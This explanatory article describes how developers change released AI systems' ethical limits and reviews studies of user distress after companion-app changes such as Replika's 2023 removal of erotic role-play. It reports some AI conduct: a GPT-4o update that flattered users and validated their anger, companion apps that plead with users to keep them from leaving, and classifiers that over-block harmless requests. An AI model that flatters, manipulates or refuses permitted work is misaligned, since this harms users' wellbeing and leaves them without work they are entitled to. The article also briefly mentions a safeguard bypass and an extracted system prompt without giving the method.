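# Changing the ethical limits of AI tools after release, and how users experience the change

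## What it means to change a released AI system's ethical behaviour

Chatbots and writing assistants run on large language models, which are programs trained on very large collections of text to write replies. Developers keep changing these systems while people are using them. These changes can affect what a system will write, what it refuses and what it encourages in its users. Some add ethical limits, some relax them, and some undo an earlier change that went wrong.

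Suppose a novelist uses such an assistant to draft a crime story. On Monday it writes a scene in which a pharmacist poisons a rival, but on Tuesday it refuses the same request. The developer may have replaced the model with a retrained one under the same product name. It may have added a sentence to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message. It may have tightened a safety classifier, a separate, smaller model that flags requests or answers as possibly harmful. A router, the software that chooses which model answers each message, may have sent her request to a different model. The cause may also lie in material she never typed. On Anthropic's Claude assistants, the safety checks cover memory, web search results and files as well as the latest message, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. It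 may also be that nobody changed anything and the second answer differed by chance.

### A patch, a new model, a withdrawal, or chance

"Conscience patch" is an informal label for a change, made after release, to the ethical limits or values that an AI system shows in use. The change can loosen a limit as well as add one. The word "patch" comes from ordinary software, where a programmer finds the faulty line and rewrites it, but language models have no such line. In Stanford HAI's *How Do We Fix and Update Large Language Models?* (2023), Eric Mitchell, then a doctoral student at Stanford, explained that when a model makes a mistake, developers do not know which of its billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) need changing. A patch to a language model therefore seldom affects only the behaviour it was meant to change.

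A new model is a different case, because the user moves, or the developer moves her, to another system. Product names don't reliably show which has happened, so the definition depends on whether the behaviour of a system already in use has changed. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, released five major updates to its model GPT-4o within about a year, each with new training, and kept the same name. In June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, with different safeguards.

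A withdrawal removes the system altogether. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes one example. On 12 June 2026 the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the end of the month. The suspension itself changed no ethical limit, although Anthropic added one before restoring access.

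Chance is hard to rule out when two answers differ. A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text and then draws one, so two runs can diverge early and end in different answers. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks something other than the most likely piece. Even at temperature zero, where it always picks the most likely piece, commercial services give varying answers. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers affects the sum. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0 instead of 0.1. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions, so the novelist's answer depends slightly on how busy the server is.

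Chance also affects whether a model refuses a request. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four small, openly available models at four temperatures, with five random starting points at each, and had another model label every answer as refusal, partial help or compliance. For 18 to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, the twenty labels were not all the same. At temperature zero the figure was still 5 to 12%, partly because of inconsistent labelling. Answers to requests for copyrighted text varied most and answers to requests about self-harm hardly varied, so chance plays the largest part in borderline cases.

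These numbers overstate how much inconsistency one user would see. A single odd answer in twenty counts as a flip, and in that case two answers picked at random from the twenty differ only one time in ten. The models were also much smaller than leading commercial ones, which may be more consistent. Still, a single refusal is weak evidence of an update, and ten in a row where there used to be none are much better evidence.

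### Where behaviour can change

Developers can change a model's ethical behaviour most deeply through post-training, the further training of an already trained model on example answers and reward signals. This shapes the model's manner, values and refusals. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), engineers first train the model on ideal answers written by people or existing models. They then let it produce its own answers, score these against reward signals, and adjust the parameters to make higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with OpenAI's written rules for its models, and whether users like the answer. To add or loosen a limit, a developer changes the examples, the signals or the weight given to each signal, and trains the model again.

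Retraining a released model is slow because the result also needs testing. Before releasing an update, OpenAI runs automated tests, hands-on trials by staff, safety evaluations and a trial with a small group of users. Reversing an update is faster because the old version still exists. In April 2025, OpenAI took about 24 hours to complete a rollback, which restores the version in use before an update.

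Post-training also has the widest side effects. The update that OpenAI rolled back combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, but together they produced a model that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. Mitchell illustrates the underlying difficulty with a model taught the name of the new British prime minister, which may give the name only in reply to one particular phrasing if it is adjusted too little, or give the same name when asked about India if it is adjusted too much. A limit on advice about poisoning can fail in the same two ways, by blocking only one wording of the question or by blocking crime fiction too. Users are not notified of these changes and see only different answers. OpenAI did not announce its April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

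Changing the system prompt alters only the text that precedes each conversation, not the model's parameters. A developer can do this in hours and undo it by restoring the old text. OpenAI edited the prompt late on a Sunday night to reduce the worst of the flattery, and began the full rollback on the Monday. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, published a comparison of the two prompts, which another person had extracted from ChatGPT. The earlier one included an instruction to adapt to the user's tone and preference during the conversation. An OpenAI employee, Aidan McLaughlin, said that the launch prompt had had unintended effects on behaviour. Such effects are the characteristic risk of this method, because an instruction written for one kind of conversation is added to all of them. Users see the change in the answers, but they see the wording only if the developer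 publishes it or someone extracts it.

A safety classifier works alongside the main model. It can check the request before the model answers, and it can also check the answer as it appears, which may cut the text off halfway. A developer can change what the classifier catches by rewriting the rules it learns from, generating new training examples and retraining it. Anthropic trained and deployed a new classifier for Fable 5 in under three weeks in June 2026. It is quicker to move the threshold, the score above which the classifier counts a request as harmful, because this needs no retraining. Either change is easy to reverse, because the main model stays as it was.

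Running a second model on every message costs money, which is one reason developers build classifiers in stages. Anthropic describes a design in which a probe that uses very little compute checks the main model's internal activity in every exchange and passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. The main side effect of any classifier is false positives, which are harmless requests that it treats as harmful.

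When a classifier flags a request, the system can use a fallback instead of refusing, which means sending the request to a different and usually less capable model. On Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, the user sees a notice of the switch and a label naming the model that answered. On Fable 5, Anthropic at first downgraded certain requests quietly, as Fortune (2026) reported. The conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. The flagged passage remains in the conversation, so it may trigger another fallback after she does. If she turns off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation until she edits the request or sends it to the weaker model herself.

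A fallback reduces the capability available to the user and can also change the limits, because models differ in what they refuse. *BioFirewall* (2026), a study of automated screening for dangerous biological sequences, tested three models from one developer on the same harmless items and recorded refusal rates of 0% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 6.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 37.6% for Claude Sonnet 5. A developer can therefore change the limits users encounter by redirecting traffic to another model, without retraining anything. This is a configuration change and can be reversed as quickly as it was made.

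Finally, a developer can remove a feature, such as image editing or the ability to open uploaded files, while leaving the model in place. Features can be removed and restored quickly, but removal is the least selective of the methods because it blocks every legitimate use along with the harmful one. It is also the hardest change to overlook, even if the developer gives no reason for it, because users notice at once that a button has disappeared or a command has stopped working.

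### Values or filter

If a model's "values" are the tendencies it keeps wherever someone runs it, only post-training changes them. Anthropic, for example, has written a long statement of principles for Claude. Fortune (2026) reported that the model uses these principles during training to critique and revise its own answers. The resulting habits stay with the model. A system prompt can shift tone and judgement throughout a conversation, but the effect ends when the developer deletes the prompt.

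Classifiers, routers and removed features filter what reaches the user without changing the underlying model. With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, two groups of customers could put the same question to the same model and get different results. An older analogy from Stanford HAI compares editing the model to correcting what a student believes, and the alternative to giving the student a notebook of corrections to consult when a certain topic comes up. Mitchell, whose group had built both kinds of system, saw an advantage in the notebook because ten thousand separate entries interfere with each other less than ten thousand edits to the same parameters.

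Someone who gets a request past a filter, with what developers call a jailbreak, reaches the unchanged model. Training in a limit changes the model itself, but it may also affect conversations that nobody meant to change. A filter can later become part of a model's values in the next version. Mitchell proposed training a copy of the model to imitate the original and its notebook of corrections together, so that the copy learns the corrections and the notebook starts again empty.

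Developers also combine the methods. Anthropic trained Fable 5 to decline dangerous requests, placed classifiers around it and analysed patterns of misuse afterwards. A user who gets a refusal with no notice attached usually cannot tell which method produced it. After an update, this problem becomes update opacity, which means that the user cannot tell why the new version answers the same input differently from the old one.

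### False positives and rare harm

Because harmful requests are rare, even an accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the requests it flags. In an invented example, 1,000 out of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of these but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It flags 990 harmful requests and 19,980 harmless ones, so about 95% of the flagged requests are harmless, including the one from the novelist with her pharmacist.

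In general, let *p* be the share of requests that are harmful, *r* the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags. The harmless share of all flags is then

*f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *rp*].

If one request in a thousand is harmful, the classifier's false-positive rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1% before half of its flags were correct. An ordinary test can hide this problem. On a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, the same classifier would flag 990 of the harmful ones and 20 of the harmless ones, so only 2% of its flags would be wrong. *ConformalGuard* (2026), a paper on setting classifier thresholds, gives the example of an email filter that sends 500 legitimate messages a day to human reviewers at a false-positive rate of 1%. If the true rate is 1.5%, it sends 750, and a balanced test would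 not reveal the error.

Moving the threshold trades one kind of mistake for the other. The rates below are invented too, for the same million requests.

| Threshold | Harmful requests caught (of 1,000) | Harmless requests flagged | Harmless share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 999 | 49,950 (5%) | 98% |
| Low, as in the example | 990 | 19,980 (2%) | 95% |
| Higher | 950 | 4,995 (0.5%) | 84% |
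| Highest | 900 | 999 (0.1%) | 53% |

As the threshold for blocking requests is lowered, the number of harmless requests blocked for each additional harmful one rises steeply. Going from the highest threshold to the next one down catches 50 more harmful requests and blocks about 80 harmless ones for each. The last step, from low to very low, catches nine more and blocks 3,330 harmless ones for each. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what harm the nine could do. A developer might accept it if one of them could help someone make a biological weapon, but nobody would accept it just to stop nine rude poems. Anthropic reasons this way about what it calls a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that it blocks on purpose so that fewer harmful ones get through.

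A better classifier can avoid part of the trade-off. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier and, in its own testing, cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). An 85% cut in the example's false positives would leave 2,997 harmless requests flagged, which would still be three quarters of all flags if the classifier still caught 99% of the harmful requests. Anthropic says the new version still generally triggers on harmful requests, but that statement doesn't give a measured catch rate.

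False positives can also fall because the developer changes what it permits. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* claims 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity and attributes part of the drop to a rule change that lets users search for software vulnerabilities with the model, though not develop ways to exploit them. A user whose request now goes through cannot tell from that alone whether the developer changed the rule or applied the existing one more accurately.

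Published rates also need careful reading, because developers count different things. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the technical paper on the staged design, gives a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic. Anthropic said at Fable 5's launch that safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. A session can contain many requests. If each request has an independent 0.1% chance of being flagged, a session of fifty requests has almost a 5% chance of at least one flag. People who work with an assistant all day will find a safeguard far more intrusive than its rate per request suggests.

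### Why developers patch after release

Deliberate safety changes make up a small share of updates. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, an article on research by the policy organisation The Future Society, examined 143 changelogs that five large developers published between October 2023 and January 2025. Only 4.8% of the updates focused on improving safety and security. That figure does not include unintended ethical changes. For example, the GPT-4o update of April 2025 was meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, but it accidentally changed how the model treated vulnerable people.

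The most obvious reason to patch a released system is harm found in use. Designers test for the problems they expect. In early 2025, the safety tests that could block a release at OpenAI dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, but the trouble that followed came from ordinary conversations. OpenAI also acknowledged that people had begun to seek deeply personal advice from ChatGPT to a degree it had not seen a year earlier. A system can thus become riskier without being changed, because people use it for something new.

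Developers need to respond quickly to new misuse or a new way around a safeguard. In June 2026 Amazon researchers reported a method of getting past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic considered the exposed capabilities to be routine defensive work that weaker models could also do, but still trained a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also produced more false positives in everyday coding.

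The government was also involved in that episode. The export controls followed official concern about the Amazon report, and Anthropic developed the new classifier in close contact with the government before the controls were lifted. Outsiders cannot know whether Anthropic would have accepted the extra false positives without that pressure. Lawsuits also put pressure on companies. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* mentions suits against OpenAI claiming that ChatGPT encouraged self-harm. A pending suit gives a company a reason to act, but does not prove that the suit prompted a particular update.

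The remaining reason for changing limits is to loosen ones that proved too broad. Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users, because otherwise it would have had to hold back the whole model for weeks or months. It planned to loosen the limits later, and customers added to the pressure to do so. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users were looking to rely less on Claude, partly because of such interventions.

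## Replika, 2023, and thirty changes to AI companions: what users lose

Replika is a companion app, a chatbot built for lasting friendship or romance rather than for tasks such as writing or programming. Its maker, Luka, offers basic conversation for free and charges for the rest. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes subscriptions of about $20 a month or $300 for life that let users make the chatbot a friend, partner, spouse, sibling or mentor. About half of all users had a romantic relationship with it. One paid feature was erotic role-play, in which the user and the chatbot exchanged flirtatious and sexual messages. Luka removed it without warning in February 2023.

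### An Italian order and a worldwide change

Italy's data protection authority had read reports that children could reach sexual content in the app that was unsuitable for them. On 3 February 2023 it ordered an immediate halt to Replika's use of data from people in Italy. Luka, the company that makes Replika, had 20 days to comply or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual revenue. In response it tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for all users worldwide. The order concerned data from Italy, so Luka itself chose to remove the feature for paying adults elsewhere.

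Users discovered the change when companions that had answered sexual messages in kind began replying "let's change the subject". They did not know why this had happened or how long it would last, and many wrote on Reddit and Discord about heartbreak and sudden sexual rejection. Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

The stock reply suggests that the company put a filter around the model, and De Freitas and colleagues mention that it may have adjusted its filters several more times. But users who had never paid, and so had never had the feature, also wrote that their companions' personalities had changed. A filter on sexual messages would explain that only if it also blocked ordinary affectionate messages.

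On 24 March, seven weeks after the order, Luka let everyone who had signed up before 1 February return to the earlier version, including the erotic role-play. The company's chief executive said that the only way to make up for users' loss was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were". People who had joined later did not get the option. A user's age cannot be determined from their sign-up date, so protecting minors now depended on the age checks.

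The Italian authority continued its investigation and fined Luka €5 million in 2025 (Harvard Gazette, *Chatbot attachment issues*, 2026). This was a quarter of the €20 million the order had mentioned.

### How close users felt to their companions

Julian De Freitas, who studies marketing at Harvard Business School, had been following the Replika forums, where users complained that they had "lost" their companions or that an update had "lobotomised" them. He told Infobae's *Por qué las actualizaciones de chatbots emocionales pueden tener impacto* (2026) that people were using the language of grief rather than that of customer complaints. Users have also called the experience "post-update blues", according to Landes's *People Are Falling in Love With AI Chatbots*, a name that covers anything from irritation at a new tone to mourning. The first two of the five studies by De Freitas and colleagues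 tried to establish how much users had lost.

The first study recruited 101 people from Replika communities on Reddit. Each participant rated eight relationships: with a stranger, an acquaintance, a colleague, a close friend, a close family member, a favourite brand, a frequently used app and their Replika. For each, they rated how far they could count on it when things went wrong and how satisfied they were with the relationship, then chose one of seven drawings of two circles, which ranged from less to more overlap. Replika scored second only to the close family member on all three measures.

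In the paper's summary, this becomes the claim that users feel closer to Replika than to their best human friend. De Freitas and colleagues asked participants only about "your close friend", which is a weaker comparison. The participants were also unusual. They felt about as close to colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands, and the researchers suggest they may have been more reclusive than average.

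In the second study, 120 Replika users imagined that their Replika had ceased to exist, and did the same for a pet and a favourite app, brand, game character, voice assistant and car. For each, they rated on a 100-point scale how strongly they agreed that they would mourn the loss and that life would have less meaning. Replika averaged 64, below the pet at 75 but above all the other items, including the brand at 47.

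The participants also rated how disappointed they would be, and their expected disappointment was not clearly greater for losing Replika than for losing their favourite app, car or game character. The losses therefore differ more in kind than in strength, since people would miss a good app without mourning it. Luka's chief executive helped to recruit this sample through the company's official Reddit and Discord channels, where users who had left in anger were least likely to be.

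### What users wrote after the update

For the third study, De Freitas and colleagues collected all 12,793 posts that 3,784 users wrote in January and February 2023 on Reddit forums with "replika" in their names. One language model sorted the posts into positive, negative and neutral, and another sorted them by emotion. Posts rose from 93 a day before the update to 374 a day after it. Negative posts rose from 23 a day to 141, and positive posts from 24 to 60.

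To test other explanations for the rise, the researchers looked at the same weeks of 2022, when nothing similar had happened, and at the weeks around a different Replika update in June 2023. In both periods the share of negative posts hardly changed or fell slightly, while in February 2023 it rose by about 11 percentage points. The time of year, or the release of an update in itself, is therefore unlikely to explain the rise.

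The negative share of posts on the forum rose after the update, but the size of the rise is less certain. The share went from 13% to 38% in the version that *Nature Human Behaviour* published in 2026, according to Harvard Gazette, and from about 25% to 38% in the earlier version, based on its daily averages. The two versions cover nearly the same weeks, so the different starting figures probably come from the method of classification. The earlier version used a model trained on tweets. The later one used a large language model, and two of the researchers checked 350 posts by hand.

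El Cronista's *¿Se puede extrañar a una inteligencia artificial?* reports a very large effect for sadness from the journal version, *d* = 2.67. *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread around them. The earlier version used the spread between days, not between people. If the journal version does the same, the figure means that almost every day after the update was sadder than almost every day before it, but it does not measure how sad a typical user was.

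Researchers hand-checked 100 posts that had been automatically labelled as sad. Of these, 65 explicitly expressed sadness, 60 tied it to changes in the user's Replika and 40 to losing the companion altogether. The number of posts labelled "joyful" also rose, which puzzled the researchers until they read them and found that many were jokes, irony, fond memories of the old companion or tips for getting around the filter.

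Posts that mentioned mental health problems, in phrases such as "I feel alone", rose from 4 to 63, and their share of all posts rose fivefold, from 0.13% to 0.65%. Over the same period, posts with the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321, about five times the number that mentioned mental health. In the journal version, about 20% of the Replika posts that described the loss of an attachment also mentioned mental health. Posts about losing a friend or partner were more than ten times as likely to mention it as posts that didn't describe such a loss.

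### Why a new limit can feel like a new person

De Freitas and colleagues explain these reactions by identity discontinuity, the user's sense that the AI is no longer the same one after an update. The idea comes from psychological research on how people judge one another, which found that changes in morality or personality disturbed the sense of identity more than changes in memories or desires did. For example, most people would sooner say that a grandmother has become someone else if she turns cruel than if she forgets her grandchildren's names but stays kind. Researchers found the same pattern among people who had watched someone close to them develop a neurodegenerative disease.

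The proposed explanation is that people care about someone's moral character because it determines how that person will treat them, so a change in character affects a relationship more than a lost memory does. A conscience patch changes the behaviour from which users infer a companion's character. When a companion that had returned a subscriber's affection for a year said "let's change the subject", it looked to him as if his partner had lost interest or come to disapprove of him, and it was hard to see the reply as a company's compliance measure.

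It is unclear whether moral traits carry the same special weight for an AI. In *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships*, a theoretical paper about robots that live with people for years, Ru (2026) warns against applying the human ranking of traits to machines. Ru expects users to weigh shared history heavily too, such as a joke that only the user and the robot understand, and expects the same change to feel different depending on how it came about and whether the user had any part in it. Nobody has yet tested these conjectures on such robots, but they fit the Replika case, in which users had no say and received no explanation.

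### Imagined updates

Forum posts cannot show that a loss of identity caused the grief, so De Freitas and colleagues ran experiments in which users of various companion apps imagined an update. Most of the 320 participants in the fourth study considered their companion a friend and had no subscription, so they were far less committed than the people in the Replika forums.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four scenarios. The companion either stayed the same or became cold, rejecting attempts to spend time together. For half of each group, the researchers added that the company let users return to the original companion. Participants then rated how much they would mourn, again on a 100-point scale.

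| Imagined update | No return offered | Return to the original offered |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| Companion turns cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |

People mourned much more when the companion had turned cold, whether or not they were offered the old version back. The offer lowered mourning for a cold companion by about 12 points, which still left it far above the level for an unchanged one. When nothing had changed, the same offer raised mourning by about 8 points. The researchers suggest that it made people wonder whether the update had altered something they could not see. If so, developers who offer an old version after a trivial update may worry users when they mean to reassure them.

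The participants who could go back also rated the cold companion as less of a break with the original, and the researchers concluded that the option works by preventing the sense of a lost identity. That conclusion is less well supported than the averages. The researchers had preregistered the hypothesis that the option would soften grief after people noticed the break, but they moved its effect to an earlier step after seeing the data. They also replaced the preregistered causal model with a simpler one, partly because it gave larger coefficients.

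The fifth study, with 302 users of companion apps, tested improvements. One group imagined that their companion understood language better. Another imagined that it could talk to thousands more people at once and was deeply in love with over 600 of them. Participants in both groups agreed that the new version was technically more capable. Mourning averaged 14 for an unchanged companion, 21 for the one with better language and 40 for the one with many lovers. The last scenario is far-fetched as a product update, but the small rise for better language suggests that users feel some loss even after a change that most developers would be proud to announce.

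Because the experiments used random assignment, they show that the imagined coldness caused the higher ratings, but participants were predicting their feelings about an event that had not happened. The forum posts record reactions to a real event, but they lack random assignment and come only from people who chose to write. De Freitas and colleagues go further and claim causal evidence that updates harm mental health. Their fourth and fifth studies measured expected mourning, the product's loss of value and the sense of a changed identity, so the evidence on mental health comes only from the posts.

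In the experiment's imagined scenario, the offer of a way back came with the change. Replika's users waited seven weeks for theirs, and the experiment cannot show how much such an offer reduces grief after that long a wait.

Some users feel vulnerable before any update happens. Researchers at the universities of Surrey and Cardiff analysed 1,131 Reddit posts about Replika and surveyed 610 American adults who had used companion apps, according to Tribuna do Paraná's *Usuários de IA criam laços emocionais e temem perder companheiros "imaginários"*. People felt more vulnerable if they saw the company as having more control over their companion, or if the companion seemed to need them. Those who thought their companion was capable of emotion reported both better well-being and greater vulnerability, so the same belief may comfort users and make changes to the companion more painful. Because the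 survey was done at a single point in time, it cannot show which of these came first.

### Thirty changes on nineteen platforms

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader basis for conclusions about updates than one company's mistake in one month. It covers 30 events on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. The researchers started from companion and general chat apps with at least a million downloads, searched the news for changes and shutdowns, and separately searched for services that no longer existed. Sixteen of the platforms were dedicated companions, including three mental-health chatbots and a robot for children. The other three were general assistants such as ChatGPT.

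They sorted the events by what had changed for the user:

| Type of change | Events | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of a service, character or model | 11 | The companion app Soulmate shut down |
| Limits on the amount or duration of interaction | 7 | Chai showed only the last 14 days of a conversation |
| Limits on what users may say or receive | 5 | Character.AI restricted romantic conversations for teenagers |
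| New underlying model, same companion | 4 | Character.AI's PipSqueak 2 made characters repetitive |
| Removal of a feature | 1 | Replika ended erotic role-play |
| Loss of one way of reaching the service | 2 | SpicyChat's iPhone app disappeared |

Half of the 30 events concerned safety or regulation, whereas fewer than 5% of the updates in the changelogs that The Future Society examined were mainly about safety and security. The two counts are compatible because Do and colleagues looked for changes that interrupted relationships, and limits on behaviour do that more often than faster replies or new file formats. Their safety and regulation category is also broad, including copyright claims and app store rules.

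Two people on the team then rated every event as high or low on four risks. Relational discontinuity means users lose something the relationship depended on, such as a model or a form of intimacy. Population vulnerability means the change directly affects children, people with mental health conditions or others at special risk. An event has a communication deficit if the company did not properly explain the change beforehand, and a transition-support deficit if it gave users no practical help, such as a way to export their conversations, temporary access to the old version or a refund. The raters agreed well. They used only facts available before or at the time of the change, so a developer could apply the same test to an update it was still planning.

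Replika's update was high on relational discontinuity and on both deficits. The GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made the model flatter its users, was low on relational discontinuity because the model and all its functions were still there. Relational discontinuity therefore measures what the company took away, regardless of how much the remaining companion's manner changed.

The ratings on communication are the most informative about conscience patches. Companies failed to give adequate notice in all five cases where they narrowed what users could say or receive. Luka gave no notice either. By contrast, companies properly announced five of the eleven withdrawals. They seem to recognize the need for a warning more often when they end a service than when they add a limit.

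### Measuring distress across events

Do and colleagues measured reactions to the 19 of the 30 events that had a clear starting date and busy enough forums. They collected about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before each event to 14 days after. They used classifiers to mark texts that expressed anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts, and a word list to measure how positive and how agitated the tone of grief was.

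The researchers then fitted an interrupted time-series model. It estimates how a forum was developing before an event, continues that line past the event, and measures how far the real posts depart from it. For one forum and one kind of distress, the expected level on day *t*, counted from the day of the change, is

baseline + trend × *t* + background + *θ* + *ψ* × *t*,

where the last two terms apply only from day 0 onwards. The jump at the moment of the change is *θ*, and *ψ* is the change in the daily trend afterwards. The background term comes from three forums that the changes did not touch, about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa. If people everywhere became gloomier in the same week, for instance because of bad news, those forums would show it. The model treats the 19 events as related cases, so that an event with few posts borrows some information from the others.

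The results for anxiety and the other classified kinds of distress are changes in odds, where the odds are the number of texts a classifier marked divided by the number it left unmarked. If a classifier had marked 1% of texts as suicidal, an 11.5% rise in the odds would bring that share to about 1.1%. The percentages in the table are converted from the published coefficients and their 95% intervals.

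| Comparison | Expression in posts | Immediate change in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| After an average event | Anxiety | +10.1% | +0.3% to +20.6% |
| | Stress | +5.8% | +0.2% to +11.9% |
| | Suicidal thoughts | +11.5% | −1.2% to +25.3% |
| High against low relational discontinuity | Suicidal thoughts | +45.6% | +10.2% to +90.9% |
| | Loneliness | +35.2% | +2.7% to +77.4% |
| | Stress | +12.3% | −1.3% to +28.0% |
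| | Depression | +9.7% | −0.6% to +20.5% |
| No transition support against some | Loneliness | +49.2% | +7.2% to +108.0% |
| | Depression | +7.7% | −3.2% to +19.2% |

Several of these intervals include zero. Do and colleagues kept such results because their criterion was whether they had the direction of an effect right, and they allowed an expected 5% of the effects they reported to have the wrong direction. Of the 22 effects that met this criterion, including those on grief and daily trends, 15 have intervals that include zero. The most certain results are those on suicidal expression and loneliness after changes that disrupted the relationship, and on loneliness where the company gave no help.

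Much of the extra distress faded. Without transition support, loneliness started higher but then fell by an additional 3.8% a day (interval 0.7% to 6.6%). At the central estimates, the difference would disappear in about ten days. After changes with high relational discontinuity, the language of grief became more agitated, as expected, but also, unexpectedly, more positive in tone. Both intervals include zero, so these results may be noise.

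### Were the forums really worse off?

Do and colleagues included a change only if it ended a service, cut off access to a companion, or drew a bad reaction from users that they could document. The averages, including the 10% rise in anxiety, therefore cover only changes that had already caused trouble, and a developer cannot use them to predict the effect of an ordinary update.

This problem affects the comparison between high and low relational discontinuity less, and probably biases it in the other direction. All eleven withdrawals were rated high, and most could qualify without complaints, while the events rated low could not. The researchers therefore compared painful losses with minor changes that had also upset people, and still found a difference. Including minor changes that nobody noticed would probably have widened the gap.

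A more serious difficulty is that the classifier for suicidal thoughts may flag posts that only discuss suicide. It relies on single words and short phrases learned from a forum for people in crisis, and people arguing about suicide or hotlines use many of the same words as people in danger. Some of the changes followed a suicide or a public debate about one, and after others, as with Replika, moderators posted hotline numbers. The background forums cannot correct for this, because nobody there was discussing the change.

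The people who post may change as well. When the Replika forums went from 93 to 374 posts a day, people with complaints wrote a disproportionate share of the additional posts. The share of distressed posts can therefore rise even if no single user feels worse. For this reason, Do and colleagues present their results as changes in what a community expresses, not as diagnoses. The systematic review *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* similarly notes that the available evidence does not establish emotional dependence on companion AI as a clinical disorder.

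### Does a warning help?

The evidence that bad communication makes matters worse is thin. Do and colleagues found no immediate difference between changes that a company had explained beforehand and those it had not. The only effect they kept appeared later, when the odds of depressive expression rose by an extra 1.4% a day after poorly communicated changes (interval −0.2% to +3.2%). If this effect is real, it would raise the odds by roughly an extra fifth over two weeks.

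The data are poorly suited to this question. With 19 events and four risks, few cases differ only in how the change was communicated. The model also uses a single starting date for each event, but testing the effect of advance notice would require separating distress after the announcement from distress after the change itself.

A small experiment gives more support for warning users. Kim and colleagues, whose work Do and colleagues summarise, ended people's conversations with an AI in an immersive environment, either suddenly or after a warning. People who were warned felt less loss, and the difference was greatest among those who had become most attached. A conversation in an experiment is very different from a relationship of several years, but in this study the researchers did control who received a warning.

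In the journal version of their study, De Freitas and colleagues compared Luka's unannounced change to Replika with OpenAI's move to GPT-5, which OpenAI announced in August 2025 and which set off the protest over GPT-4o. Infobae reported that the negative share of posts in the ChatGPT forum rose from 20% to 33%, peaked immediately, and then fell faster than it had in the Replika forums. The announcement may have softened the reaction, but it is at least as likely that fewer people were romantically attached to ChatGPT. Two cases are too few to separate these explanations.

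There is somewhat better evidence for practical help than for advance notice. This is plausible, because a user who knows a week ahead that her companion will forget everything can only wait, unless the company also gives her a way to save the conversations. Soulmate's users were in roughly that position, since the company announced the shutdown about a week ahead and offered nothing that Do and colleagues could count as support. By contrast, when Inflection turned to business customers, it let users of its assistant Pi export their conversations.

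### Protecting minors and hurting users

Studies so far hardly measure whether the restrictions achieved their purpose. Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, is the clearest case. After a 14-year-old user died by suicide, the company came under intense legal and regulatory pressure. It introduced a separate version for teenagers that restricted romantic and other mature conversations. In October 2025 it announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chat by late November, and it limited them to two hours a day until the ban took full effect.

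Some of the young users suffered from the loss, report Do and colleagues, citing a study of several online communities, *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026). The restriction was introduced because of these teenagers, who also bear most of the harm from it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues include safety interventions among the events that end a relationship without closure for the user, and they expect more such endings as laws require companies to protect vulnerable people.

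That loss does not show that the ban was wrong. The data can include a teenager who writes that he has lost his best friend, but they cannot identify any teenager the ban may have kept from harm. The size of the benefit is unknown, and comparing posts from before and after the change cannot measure it. Do and colleagues found no additional effect for vulnerable populations, but that is not reassuring, because only nine of their 30 events fell into that group, the model covered just 19 events, and the forums are open to adults as well as teenagers.

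To keep sexual content from minors, Luka, the company behind Replika, removed it for every adult customer, most of whom had nothing to do with the Italian complaint. A limit that applies only to minors spares adults, but it requires the company to know who is a minor. Better age checks would therefore have protected children and let adults keep the content. Luka had the means to start with these checks, since it was strengthening them at the same time.

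De Freitas has argued that the harm comes from companies abruptly interrupting the bond, not from the bond itself, but his own research makes that hard to accept in full. When he and his colleagues said goodbye to several popular companion apps 1,200 times, 37% of the replies were manipulative attempts to keep them from leaving, such as pleas that the companion needed them. A company that builds attachment this way contributes to the grief users feel when it later changes the app. For a teenager, ending such a bond may do less harm than continuing it, even if it hurts.

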